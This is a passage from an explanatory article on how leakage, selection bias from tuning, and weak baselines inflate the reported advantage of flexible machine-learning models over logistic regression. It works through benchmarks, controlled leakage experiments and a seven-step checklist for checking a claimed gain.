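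A default logistic regression also has no curves or interactions. Suppose a disease affects 30% of young people, 10% of the middle-aged and 30% of the old, and the three groups are equally large. A logistic regression with age as its only input can't represent a risk that falls and then rises, so it gives everyone the same risk and has an AUC of 0.50. A tree can separate the middle-aged from the rest with two splits, which gives an AUC of 0.62. The tree's lead of 0.12 is real, but adding the square of age to the regression raises its AUC to 0.62 as well.

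The best-known audit of neglected baselines concerns recommender systems, which use the past choices of many users to predict what a user will want to buy or watch. It began as a conference paper, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019). For the longer version, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), the team reran neural networks that prestigious conferences had published between 2015 and 2018. Simple methods, such as linear models or recommending whatever the most similar users liked, outperformed 11 of the 12 networks whose results the team could reproduce. None of the networks was consistently better than older methods that also learn from data.

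Many of the original papers compared a carefully tuned network with untuned baselines, or with earlier networks that had only beaten weak baselines. Peer reviewers at leading conferences failed to catch this problem for several years. The audit covers only one field up to 2018, so it can't show how common the problem is today.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a team tries a model in k settings that are all equally good, with a true AUC of A. Each measured score is A plus random noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the noise is independent from one setting to the next, the highest score stays below A + zσ only when all k scores do:

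P(highest score ≤ A + zσ) = Φ(z)^k

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For k = 50, the probability is one half when Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/50) = 0.986, which means z = 2.2. So half the time, the best of 50 scores is more than 2.2σ too high. The average is slightly larger, because the highest score is occasionally very high:

E(highest score) = A + σ × ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz ≈ A + 2.25σ

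where φ is the height of the bell curve. The table gives the same average for other numbers of settings.

| Settings tried | Average excess of the best score | Excess if σ is 0.01 AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.015 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 0.022 |
| 200 | 2.75σ | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 0.032 |

If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.01, a new model tried in 50 settings will seem about 0.02 better than an equally good baseline tried once. For an AUC near 0.75, noise that small requires roughly 1,200 positive and 1,200 negative cases. With 100 of each, the standard deviation is about 0.034, and the best of 50 independent scores would be almost 0.08 too high.

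In practice the excess is usually smaller, because scores on the same rows tend to rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two settings, only a share 1 − ρ of the noise variance differs between them, and the average excess for 50 settings shrinks to

2.25σ × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.71σ, or 0.007 in the example. The shared luck adds little to the gap, because a baseline tested on the same rows gets most of it too. Real differences between settings also reduce the inflation, because the search then chooses partly on true performance.

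A fresh test set and the held-back fold in nested cross-validation both remove the bias that comes from picking the best-scoring settings, because neither is used to choose them. Giving the baseline as many tuning trials as the new model is a weaker remedy, because the biases cancel only if both models' scores are equally noisy.

### How large the bias was in experiments

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on at least 1,000 simulated datasets. Each had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 gene measurements unrelated to the class. They used cross-validation to tune two classifiers, a support vector machine and one that assigned each sample to the class with the nearest average. They then tested each tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples.

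| Classifier | Error in the cross-validation used for tuning | Error on new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class average | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% |

In more than a fifth of the datasets, the cross-validated error was over 20 points too low. Varma and Simon explain the bias by supposing that every setting has the same true error and that each estimate is independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The lowest of k estimates is then too low with probability 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 99.9% for ten settings.

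On pure noise, where the true error is 50% for any number of samples, nested cross-validation was slightly too pessimistic, giving the nearest-average classifier an error of 54.2%. A likely cause is that removing one sample from a balanced dataset shifts the average of its class away from it. Varma and Simon attribute the difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the reason when sample size doesn't affect the true error. On data with some real signal, nested cross-validation gave the support vector machine an error of 35.3%, compared with 32.0% on new samples.

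*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces nested cross-validation to work the statistician Mervyn Stone did before 2006, and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be in practice.

With more data the bias is much smaller. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used 13 standard datasets, most with several hundred training rows. They took kernel ridge regression, a flexible classifier with only two settings, and compared tuning it once on all the data with tuning it separately within each training portion. Tuning on all the data lowered the reported error by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, with a median of 0.2. This is far too small to explain gaps like the 33 points in Dutch travel, but well-designed classifiers often differ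 by only a few tenths of a point, so the bias can change which one ranks first.

It also favours some models over others. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot took a common shortcut by tuning on the first five of 100 random splits and using the median settings for all 100. On a heart disease dataset, this lowered the error of kernel ridge regression by 1.0 points and that of a Gaussian process classifier by 0.3. The shortcut significantly favoured kernel ridge regression on five of the 13 datasets. When only kernel ridge regression was tuned this way, it appeared significantly better than two models that it tied with in a fair test.

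More tuning can even make a model worse. Giving kernel ridge regression a separate scale setting for each input improved its cross-validation score on the heart data but raised its test error from 16.7% to 22.8%, because the search had overfitted the extra settings to the 170 training rows.

By contrast, when a study compares only a few stable models, the bias may be absent or negligible, according to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on models that predict the properties of chemicals. A team that tries three versions of a model on 50,000 rows has little reason to worry about it.

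### Hand's "illusion of progress"

Even a correctly measured gain may be of little use. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand argued that simple methods usually perform almost as well as sophisticated ones, and that uncertainties the usual comparisons ignore can outweigh the difference.

One of these uncertainties is population drift. A bank that builds a credit model on past customers will use it on future ones, whose circumstances may differ. Another is selectivity bias, because the bank has repayment records only for applicants it accepted. The definition of the outcome can also be somewhat arbitrary, as when a bank must decide how many missed payments count as a default. A classifier that wins by half a point on a random sample of old data may have no advantage once any of these things changes.

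The journal printed several replies. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that developers often oversell new methods and should validate them more thoroughly, but denied that this means there has been no important progress, since the easiest gains come first. Stine, also in a *Comment*, wrote that he had expected someone with Hand's experience to offer a rich set of examples in which complex models fail. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, added evidence that simple rules do well and that extra complexity brings diminishing returns. He also described an exception to Hand's argument, a method for comparing classifiers when nobody knows how common each outcome will be or how serious each kind of error will be.

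In his *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that there had been substantial advances and questioned only whether they are as great in real problems as people often claim. He agreed with Friedman's example of software that reads handwritten zip codes, but pointed out that the way people write digits probably changes little over time.

The London travel data offer one test of Hand's claim about drift. Boosted trees tuned with household folds beat the baseline by 0.045 in log loss in cross-validation, and by 0.042 on the following year's trips. One year in one city is weak evidence, but it shows that drift doesn't always erase a small advantage.

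### Random forests on 243 datasets

A large benchmark can show how big the advantage typically is. In *Random forest versus logistic regression*, Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018) compared the two methods on 243 datasets from OpenML, a public collection. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times on each dataset. They left both methods at their default settings because most applied researchers do, so they never picked the best score from several settings.

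The random forest had a mean AUC of 0.867 and logistic regression 0.826, a difference of 0.041 (95% interval 0.031 to 0.053). The forest had the higher AUC on 72% of the datasets, and where logistic regression was better, the difference was small. In a test on 67 datasets from biology and medicine, tuning the forest added about 0.01.

The forest's lead in accuracy grew with the number of inputs, and especially with the number of inputs per row. When a dataset had more than 100 rows per input, the two methods were nearly equal. One explanation is that more inputs allow more interactions for the forest to model. Another is that the logistic regression, which had no penalty, overfitted most when there were many inputs per row. The benchmark can't separate the two explanations, but if the second is correct, a penalised regression would probably have narrowed the gap.

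*Don't dismiss logistic regression* found a larger lead, 0.061, on 556 OpenML datasets. The lead was 0.077 on the 277 datasets with 5 to 110 inputs and 50 to 2,500 rows. The study calls its baseline "naive" and proposes a hybrid in which the analyst extracts important interactions and adds them to the regression.

### Equal tuning on 51 datasets

A more recent benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), gives the linear model the same tuning budget as the other models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept only 51. They rejected duplicates, artificial data, datasets with leaks that could not be fixed, and data for which a random split would be wrong, such as several rows from one person. They kept nine of the 72 datasets in one well-known OpenML collection. The 243 datasets used in 2018 also came from OpenML but were checked less, which is a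 reason to trust their average less.

The team ran most models with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives, and chose among these settings by eight-fold cross-validation within the training data. They then scored the chosen settings on separate test rows, and repeated the procedure over 9 or 30 splits of each dataset.

The public leaderboard ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and places every version of the linear model below an untuned random forest. But Elo depends on how often a model wins, not by how much, and it pools different kinds of task. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims of state-of-the-art performance, analyses the benchmark's three kinds of task separately: 30 yes-or-no tasks, 8 with more than two categories and 13 numerical tasks.

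The yes-or-no tasks suit logistic regression. The table summarises AUC differences calculated from the scores that Erickson and colleagues published for 29 of them. CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, was the best single model after ordinary tuning. An explainable boosting machine learns one curve for each input and a joint effect for each selected pair, then adds them up.

| Comparison | Median lead over logistic regression | Mean lead | Datasets where logistic regression scored higher |
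|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, both at defaults | 0.002 | 0.011 | 13 |
| Random forest, both tuned | 0.010 | 0.019 | 6 |
| Explainable boosting machine, both tuned | 0.014 | 0.024 | 4 |
| CatBoost, both tuned | 0.021 | 0.030 | 3 |

So the best tuned trees have a real advantage over a tuned logistic regression, typically about 0.02. A team that picks the best of 50 independent scores with a σ of 0.01 can gain the same amount by luck alone, so a study that tunes carelessly could report twice the true lead, or find one where none exists.

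In TabArena, the random forest and logistic regression performed almost equally well at default settings, unlike in the 2018 benchmark. The choice of datasets probably explains part of the change. The baseline also differs, since TabArena's logistic regression rescales its inputs and penalises large weights by default.

Tuning raised the random forest's AUC by 0.011 on average, close to the 0.01 found in 2018. It changed logistic regression's AUC by 0.003 or less on most datasets, but raised it from 0.777 to 0.816 on data about customers leaving a phone company. CatBoost gained almost nothing on average from trying 200 extra settings, because its defaults are good. A team that reported CatBoost's best validation score would still have seen an apparent improvement, though nearly all of it would have been due to chance.

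The explainable boosting machine achieved about four fifths of CatBoost's mean lead. Since it combines at most two inputs at a time, most of the advantage on these datasets seems to come from curves and pairwise interactions. An analyst could add such terms to a logistic regression, as with the square of age above, but finding the right ones among dozens of inputs takes effort, and a boosted model does it automatically.

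The ranking of the flexible models depends on how much extra work goes into each one. The top three on the main leaderboard, two neural networks and a version of boosted trees, rank above CatBoost only because of an extra step that combines predictions made with many different settings. A paper that applied this step only to its own model could therefore claim a lead over almost any rival.

TabPFN, the pretrained neural network mentioned in the civil war section, avoids part of the tuning problem because it works well without tuning. Its second version handles up to 10,000 training rows and 500 inputs. At default settings, it beat the tuned logistic regression on 18 of the 19 yes-or-no datasets with published scores, and its median lead across the 19 was 0.015. Tuned CatBoost had the same median lead. Two of the benchmark's authors also helped develop TabPFN, but the benchmark tested all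 the models on the same splits. These results are from 2025, and pretrained models have been improving quickly, so the best may now lead by more.

### Data on which flexible models clearly win

Tuned CatBoost's lead over logistic regression varied widely between datasets. On eight of the 29 yes-or-no tasks, including predicting diabetes, blood donation and attendance at a fitness class, CatBoost led by less than 0.01 or lost. On the three it lost, the difference was smaller than the variation from one split to the next. CatBoost had intermediate leads of 0.01 to 0.04 on four datasets for predicting credit problems.

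On five tasks the lead was 0.07 or more.

| Task | Logistic regression, tuned | Explainable boosting machine, tuned | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a driver accept a coupon? | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.843 |
| Will a customer leave a phone company? | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 |
| Will a customer leave a bank? | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.870 |
| Does a molecule have a biological effect? | about 0.79 | 0.863 | 0.875 |
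| Will a Polish company go bankrupt? | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.961 |

For three of the five, curves and pairs of inputs account for essentially the whole lead. CatBoost has a further lead of 0.036 on the coupon data, where whether a driver accepts probably depends on the type of coupon, the time, the destination and the passengers all at once.

The advantage is often much larger when the outcome is a physical quantity or a price, where the baseline is ordinary linear regression. In predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section, linear regression had a typical error of 4.75 decibels, compared with 1.33 for CatBoost. For diamond prices, CatBoost reduced the error from $1,143 to $521. This fits the 2019 clinical review's explanation that machine learning does best when the inputs largely determine the outcome. A diamond's size and quality almost entirely determine its price, whereas a person's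 decision to give blood depends partly on factors that surveys don't record.

CatBoost also did better on tasks with more than two categories, where its log loss was 23% to 61% lower than the linear model's on six datasets. But the largest difference may reflect a poor baseline, even in this careful benchmark. On the hiva_agnostic dataset, several very different models had almost the same log loss, between 0.174 and 0.177, which suggests there was little to learn. The linear model's log loss was 0.449, with or without tuning. A model that finds no signal should do about as well as one that predicts the average rates, so the linear model was probably far too confident, and a stronger penalty than the search allowed might have removed most of the difference.

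Erickson and colleagues also added no new inputs to the benchmark's datasets, whereas a specialist building a logistic regression would normally create some, such as ratios or interactions known to matter. They excluded data that change over time, so their results can't settle Hand's question of how much of a model's advantage remains when the population drifts.

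## Controlled experiments: how much each error adds for each kind of model

In a controlled experiment, researchers start from a correct test, introduce one error and measure how much the score changes. This isolates the effect of that error, whereas reruns of published studies often correct several faults at once and cover only a few studies. An error widens the gap between a flexible model and the baseline only if it helps the flexible model more, so the most useful experiments report results for each model separately.

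Roth ran the largest set of these experiments, on 2,047 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and a median of 1,901 rows and 18 inputs. In most experiments, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation twice on each dataset, with the same folds and random seed, and committed the error in only one of the two runs. As a check, Roth compared correct runs that differed only in their random seed. Logistic regression gave identical results, and the AUC of random forests typically varied by about 0.003, so smaller effects could be chance.

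*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used a similar design, with 600 paired comparisons across eight datasets (two of them artificial), three kinds of model, five errors and five random splits. The study is much smaller than Roth's, but it gives the average effect of the three harmful errors on each kind of model, so readers can calculate how the errors change the gap.

### Preprocessing with and without the outcome

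Textbooks often warn against scaling the inputs before splitting the data, because the averages and standard deviations are then calculated partly from the test rows. In Roth's experiments, this changed the AUC by 0.000 on average for both logistic regression and random forests. Sharma found the same for scaling, and a change of −0.001 for filling missing values with each column's median before the split.

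The effect is small because the test rows hardly change the averages. In a dataset of 1,901 rows, an input's mean over four of the five folds typically differs from its mean over all rows by about 1% of a standard deviation. The calculation also doesn't use the outcome, so it gives the model no information about which test rows are positive.

Preprocessing that uses the outcome is much more harmful. Target encoding, for example, replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome of its rows. If a category has two rows and the analyst computes the average before splitting the data, half of a test row's encoded value comes from its own outcome. On 1,208 datasets with categories, Roth found that this error added 0.021 to the AUC. Sharma added a column of random categories to each dataset and varied the number of rows per category. Logistic regression's AUC rose by 0.059 with about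 two rows per category and by 0.006 with about 50.

Kapoor and Narayanan's list of leakage types has a single entry for preprocessing training and test data together. That entry covers both the harmless scaling step and the civil war studies' imputation, which used the outcome and inflated the flexible models' AUCs by 0.12 or more. A reviewer who finds that a study preprocessed its data before the split still needs to know whether the preprocessing used the outcome.

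### Copies of test rows in the training data

The first section describes Roth's ranking of six models by how much they gain from copied rows, from naive Bayes (least) to single decision trees (most). The average gains are modest. At a duplication rate of 10%, AUC rose by 0.024 for a decision tree and 0.004 for naive Bayes, according to Roth's summary page, *Which leakage types actually matter?* (2026).

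The ranking uses the average gain divided by its standard deviation across datasets, so it reflects both the size and the consistency of the gain. The one exception to the ranking was at a duplication rate of 5%, where nearest neighbours ranked slightly above decision trees.

Sharma added copies of 20% of the test rows, with their outcomes, to the training data. The AUC rose by 0.026 for random forests, 0.014 for nearest neighbours and 0.007 for logistic regression. In Roth's study nearest neighbours gained more than forests, but both studies found that forests gain more than logistic regression. In Sharma's experiment the error added 0.019 to the forest's lead over logistic regression. That is almost twice the median lead of 0.010 that tuned forests had over tuned logistic regression in the TabArena benchmark.

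The effects behind these averages varied widely between datasets. On five of Sharma's eight datasets, the models already had an average AUC above 0.95 without any error, so they had little room to improve. Copied rows raised AUC by an average of 0.002 on those five datasets and 0.037 on the other three.

### Selecting inputs on all the data

Some errors help the baseline more than the complex model. Sharma added between 150 and 300 columns of random noise to each dataset, then kept the 25 columns that best tracked the outcome, using either the training rows only or all the rows to choose them. The table shows how much each harmful error raised the AUC and changed the forest's lead over logistic regression.

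| Error | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Change in the forest's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of test rows in the training data | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.026 | +0.019 |
| Inputs selected on all rows | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.007 | −0.018 |
| Target encoding on all rows | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.021 | −0.005 |

Suppose a forest's true lead over logistic regression is 0.010. With copied rows in the training data, the reported lead would be 0.029. If the analyst instead selected the inputs using all the rows, logistic regression would appear better by 0.008.

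The chosen noise columns correlate slightly with the outcome in the test data too, like the invented genetic variants in the clinical section. Logistic regression adds up its inputs, so it combines many weak signals of this kind well. Sharma suggests that a forest can give less weight to irrelevant columns.

The best-known real example also involves linear models. Around 2000, several teams reported that the activity of two or three genes was enough to distinguish tumours from healthy tissue, or one type of leukaemia from another, almost without error. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) showed that such results depended on using the test samples to help choose the genes. They used 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes each and 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes each.

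| Data | Error rate, genes chosen once on all samples | Error rate, genes chosen again in each training portion |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6.5% | About 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% | About 5% |
| Colon tissue with shuffled labels | Close to 0% | 40% to 45% |

The first two rows are for Fisher's linear discriminant, which classifies by a weighted sum, much like logistic regression. The third is for a linear support vector machine. Ambroise and McLachlan also shuffled the labels so that the genes contained no information about them, but the faulty test still showed almost no errors with 128 selected genes. A team that compared a correctly tested neural network with one of these published linear results would have wrongly concluded that the network was worse.

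This error matters mainly when a dataset has many inputs relative to its number of rows. In Roth's experiments it added 0.001 on 72 typical datasets. On 49 datasets with more than one input for every ten rows, it added 0.018 on average, and up to 0.10 on datasets with about as many inputs as rows.

### Oversampling before the split

When one outcome is rare, analysts often add rows to balance the data. They may copy existing rows, as in the Dutch travel study, or create artificial ones. SMOTE, a popular method, creates a new row between a row with the rare outcome and one of its nearest neighbours with the same outcome. If the analyst does this before splitting the data, some artificial training rows will be near-copies of test rows, and other artificial rows will be in the test set itself.

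Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found this error in research on premature birth. Many teams had used the same public dataset of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the womb, 38 from pregnancies that ended early. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt 11 studies that had reported very high scores, first oversampling before the split and then oversampling only the training data. The table shows the six studies that reported an AUC for all the recordings.

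| Model | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, first study | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Support vector machine, second study | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| AdaBoost | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

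The original articles left out some details, so the team had to guess them and chose the most favourable options. Even so, they could come close to the published scores only by making the error, which is strong but indirect evidence that the original teams had made it. In a separate test on 10,000 rows of random numbers with random outcomes, applying SMOTE before the split gave an AUC of 0.95, while applying it after the split gave 0.48.

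None of these six models is a logistic regression, so the rebuilt studies don't show how the error changes the gap. The last row suggests that a model can benefit from the error without memorising anything, since quadratic discriminant analysis describes each group only by its averages, variances and correlations. The artificial recordings lie between just 38 real ones, which probably makes the enlarged group unusually compact and easy to recognise. A plain logistic regression can't use differences in spread, so it would probably gain less.

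Oversampling the rare outcome before cross-validation inflates results more when that outcome is rarer. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, tested this error on 15 datasets of measurements from medical scans, where it inflated the AUC of the best model by up to 0.34. In a simulation with random outcomes, the inflation grew by roughly 0.10 each time the ratio of common to rare outcomes rose by one. Discarding rows of the common outcome before the split, which creates no new rows, inflated the AUC by at most 0.042.

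Demircioğlu also applied these results to a published claim that software could detect bone metastases that radiologists can't see. The original team reported an AUC of 0.85 but described oversampling the data before splitting it. Demircioğlu estimates that the true AUC could be between 0.65 and 0.70. Of 34 papers from 2023 that used or discussed resampling scan data, five probably made the same error.

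### Choosing the best of ten configurations or seeds

Roth measured a gain of 0.040 from choosing the best of ten configurations by test score instead of picking one at random. Only part of that gain is inflation. The pool held nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five single decision trees. Single trees usually predict worse than forests, so a search that never touched the test data would also have beaten a random pick. Comparing against the configuration with the best cross-validation score on the training data would have isolated the inflation.

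Roth estimates that, at the median dataset size, about 90% of the effect is luck. The estimate is based on another experiment, which selected only among random seeds. A lucky seed doesn't make a method better, so Roth treats the whole gain from choosing the best seed as luck. But Roth reports two different gains for the best of ten seeds, 0.045 in one experiment and 0.016 for random forests in another, and does not explain the difference. With the smaller figure, luck would account for only about 40% of the 0.040 effect.

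The smaller figure seems more believable. It comes from a series in which the gain rose from 0.012 with five seeds to 0.026 with 100, which matches the calculation for the best of many scores if the standard deviation between seeds is 0.010. The larger figure would require a standard deviation of 0.029, about ten times the typical variation in Roth's check of correct runs. Perhaps the seed in that experiment also changed which rows were in the test set. Even 0.010 is higher than the typical 0.003, but a minority of small, noisy datasets could raise the average that much.

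With only one configuration there is nothing to choose, so the average change should be zero. Roth instead found −0.021, with an increase in only 20% of the datasets, and attributes it to noise in a single test score. Noise would not push so many datasets in the same direction, so the two runs probably differed in some other way. In a related experiment on choosing between algorithms, the AUC rose by 0.013 whether there were one, five or eleven candidates, so the choice can't have caused that rise either. The 0.040 could therefore be wrong by around 0.02 as a measure of the benefit of choosing, and how much of that benefit is real is a separate question.

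Logistic regression gained nothing from trying more seeds, because its fitting algorithm arrives at the same weights every time. A team that reports the best of 100 seeds for its forest would add an average of about 0.026 to its lead over logistic regression, and trying 100 seeds for the baseline as well would not cancel the error.

Using the test data to decide when to stop training added 0.008 on average. This error can also widen the gap between machine-learning models and simple baselines, because boosted trees and neural networks learn in steps and often need a stopping point, while a logistic regression normally runs until its weights settle.

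### Effects of sample size and signal strength

Roth repeated four of the experiments on random subsets of larger datasets. The table shows the average rise in AUC.

| Error | 50 rows | 200 rows | 1,000 rows | 2,000 rows | 5,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all data | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Best configuration by test score | 0.115 | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
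| Best of ten seeds | 0.137 | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Oversampling before the split | 0.247 | 0.177 | 0.079 | 0.069 | Not reported | Not reported |

The gain from choosing the best seed falls by a factor of eight between 2,000 and 5,000 rows. Chance variation normally shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, which would reduce the gain by a factor of only 1.6. The set of datasets also changes at that point, from 239 with at least 2,000 rows to 152 with at least 10,000. Choosing the best seed may therefore still inflate results at 5,000 rows or more.

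The gain from choosing a configuration hardly shrinks in the largest samples, where luck should matter little. Roth attributes most of the remaining gain to real differences between the algorithms. Forests presumably outperform single trees in samples of 2,000 rows too, which is another reason to think luck explains less than 90% of the effect at that size.

Oversampling before the split inflates performance less in larger samples, which Roth attributes to models relying less on the leaked rows when they have plenty of real data. A larger sample helps only if the inputs carry information about the outcome. In Demircioğlu's simulation with random outcomes, the inflation was largely independent of the sample size, and Vandewiele and colleagues got their AUC of 0.95 from 10,000 random rows.

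*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) directly compares strong and weak signals in brain imaging. It uses ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict three facts about young people from the connections between regions of their brains. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values in one of the study's four datasets, with about 400 to 600 participants, and how much each error changed that correlation.

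| Predicted fact | Correlation in a correct test | Connections selected on all data | 20% of participants duplicated | Covariates removed on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Reasoning score | 0.30 | +0.17 | +0.14 | −0.09 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | +0.47 | +0.28 | −0.06 |

Selecting connections on all the data made a useless model of attention problems appear to reach a correlation of 0.48. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a much-cited 2017 article on suicidal thoughts in young people, now retracted, whose model had no predictive power once other researchers removed this error. The error did the least harm in the largest of the four datasets, which had almost 8,000 children.

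The error in the last column lowers the score. Researchers often subtract the effects of covariates (other variables that could explain the result) from their data, and doing this before the split made the predictions look worse than they were. If a study did this only to its baseline, the baseline's inflation would be negative, which would widen the gap between the model and the baseline.

Duplicated participants inflated this linear model's score far more than copied rows inflated logistic regression's in Sharma's experiment. The different measures may explain some of the gap, but the number of inputs probably matters too. This model had roughly 1,800 inputs (5% of about 36,000 connections) for a few hundred people. A linear model with more weights than rows can memorise its training data, so copies can also inflate a regression baseline's score on data like these.

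### Why these averages are smaller than the published collapses

Most of the average effects in Roth's and Sharma's experiments are below 0.05, whereas correcting the validation of the Dutch travel study lowered the forest's accuracy by 33 percentage points. Much of the difference comes from the number of copies. The experiments duplicated 5% to 30% of the rows, but 76% of the test trips in the balanced Dutch data had a match in the training data. Inflation from copies is proportional to their share, so if only 10% of the Dutch trips had had a match, the forest would have gained about 4 points.

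The experiments also mostly don't measure the leak that occurs when the same person, household or hospital appears in both the training and test data. Owners of public datasets usually remove the columns that identify these groups, so Roth could test a grouped split on only one dataset, about clicks on advertisements, where splitting by row added 0.01. If other datasets contain several rows from one person, the "correct" run has the same leak as the faulty one, and the difference between the two doesn't show it.

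Having members of one family in both the training and test sets is a weaker form of this leak. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that it raised the correlation by at most 0.02, partly because most participants had no relatives in the data. Among twins alone, the rise was 0.02 to 0.04. Twins have similar brains, but a traveller's drives to and from work are more alike, with nearly identical inputs and usually the same outcome.

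Datasets with a time order are almost as rare in these collections. Roth found only 14 suitable datasets with real dates. On those, a random split scored 0.023 higher on average than a test on later data, after adjusting for the amount of training data. The difference varied a lot between datasets, and only 8 of the 14 showed any increase. On 92 datasets of exchange rates, which are nearly impossible to predict from their past, the difference was −0.006, which is close to zero, as expected if the method works.

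Neither Roth nor Sharma tested proxies for the outcome. This probably matters less for the gaps between models, since the proxies in the civil war data helped logistic regression about as much as they helped boosted trees.

The choice of cases also matters, because reruns mostly cover studies with unusually large gaps, while a benchmark average includes many easy datasets where no error can add much. The published cases involve outcomes that are hard to predict, such as civil war and self-injury, and Rosenblatt's results suggest that leakage has the largest effect on results for such outcomes.

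Published studies can also contain several errors at once. Roth combined four (scaling, input selection, duplicates and tuning on the test data), and in 92% of the datasets the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. In the typical dataset it was 3% of that sum. Roth suggests that the strongest error limits the total, but then the total should be close to the largest single effect, and it was far below it. The result therefore needs another explanation before anyone relies on it. The experiments also don't include the combination found in the London travel data, where row-wise folds led the tuning to choose deeper trees, which then gained even more from the same folds.

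## How to check a claimed gain

A reader can check a reported lead over logistic regression in seven steps. The article alone may be enough for the first two, but the rest usually require the code, the data or both. The first step is to identify the claim, because it determines which data split is right and which inputs are fair.

| Step | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| State which new cases the claim is about | A test on the wrong kind of case | Faults within the test itself |
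| Choose a split that imitates those cases | The same person, place or period on both sides | Links between rows that no column records |
| Fit every learned step inside the training portion | Imputation, input selection or oversampling that used test rows | Inputs that already contain the outcome |
| Ask whether each input is available at prediction time | Proxies for the outcome | Near-copies of test rows |
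| Give the baseline the same inputs and tuning | A weak baseline | Leakage that rewards memorising |
| Rerun everything with shuffled outcomes | Steps that used the test outcomes | Proxies and weak baselines |
| Test on separately collected data | Most leakage between training and test rows | Weak baselines, and proxies that both datasets contain |

### The claim and the split

If an article claims only that a model "predicts how people travel", a reader still needs to know whether the people, the city and the year will be new to the model when someone uses it. The reviewers' checklist in *Model validation in machine learning* starts with this question. It also lists "10-fold CV" as a warning sign if the article doesn't state what the researchers divided into ten.

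The effective sample size also depends on the claim. If the claim is about new people, 600 brain recordings from 30 people are much closer to 30 cases than to 600. In an invented example in the same guide, accuracy falls from 97% to 71% when the analyst holds out one person at a time instead of splitting the data by recording. In another, it falls from 93% to 77% when the analyst holds out each hospital in turn instead of mixing them. Accuracy at the individual hospitals ranges from 61% to 89%, so the separate results are more useful than the average.

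In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) found a smaller effect in real data on 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. A penalised logistic regression predicted three-year survival from gene activity with an AUC of 0.717 when the data were split by sample and 0.682 when each study was held out in turn.

A grouped split protects only against recorded links between samples. Even with whole studies held out, Korkmaz's software found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples on opposite sides of the split. Some may come from patients who appear in more than one study, and others may be similar tumours, since the count depends on the similarity threshold. Some inflation seems possible because the software counted only pairs that the split had separated, although Korkmaz writes that the duplicates did not inflate this score.

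### Learned steps and inputs

A learned step is anything the analyst calculates or chooses from the data, such as the values that fill gaps, the selection of inputs, the model's settings, or the cut-off between "yes" and "no". A reader can check whether the code runs any of these steps on the full dataset before splitting it. Scikit-learn's Pipeline tool prevents this error for ordinary preprocessing by refitting each step on the training portion of every fold.

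Steps that use the outcome deserve the most attention. Scaling the data does not use it. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an invented example in which scaling before the split raises accuracy by almost six points, but doing so made no measurable difference in Roth's experiments, so it is a poor reason to dismiss a large gain.

The reader should ask when each input's value becomes available. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that the company Epic released to hospitals across the United States to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics, which doctors typically give after diagnosing sepsis.

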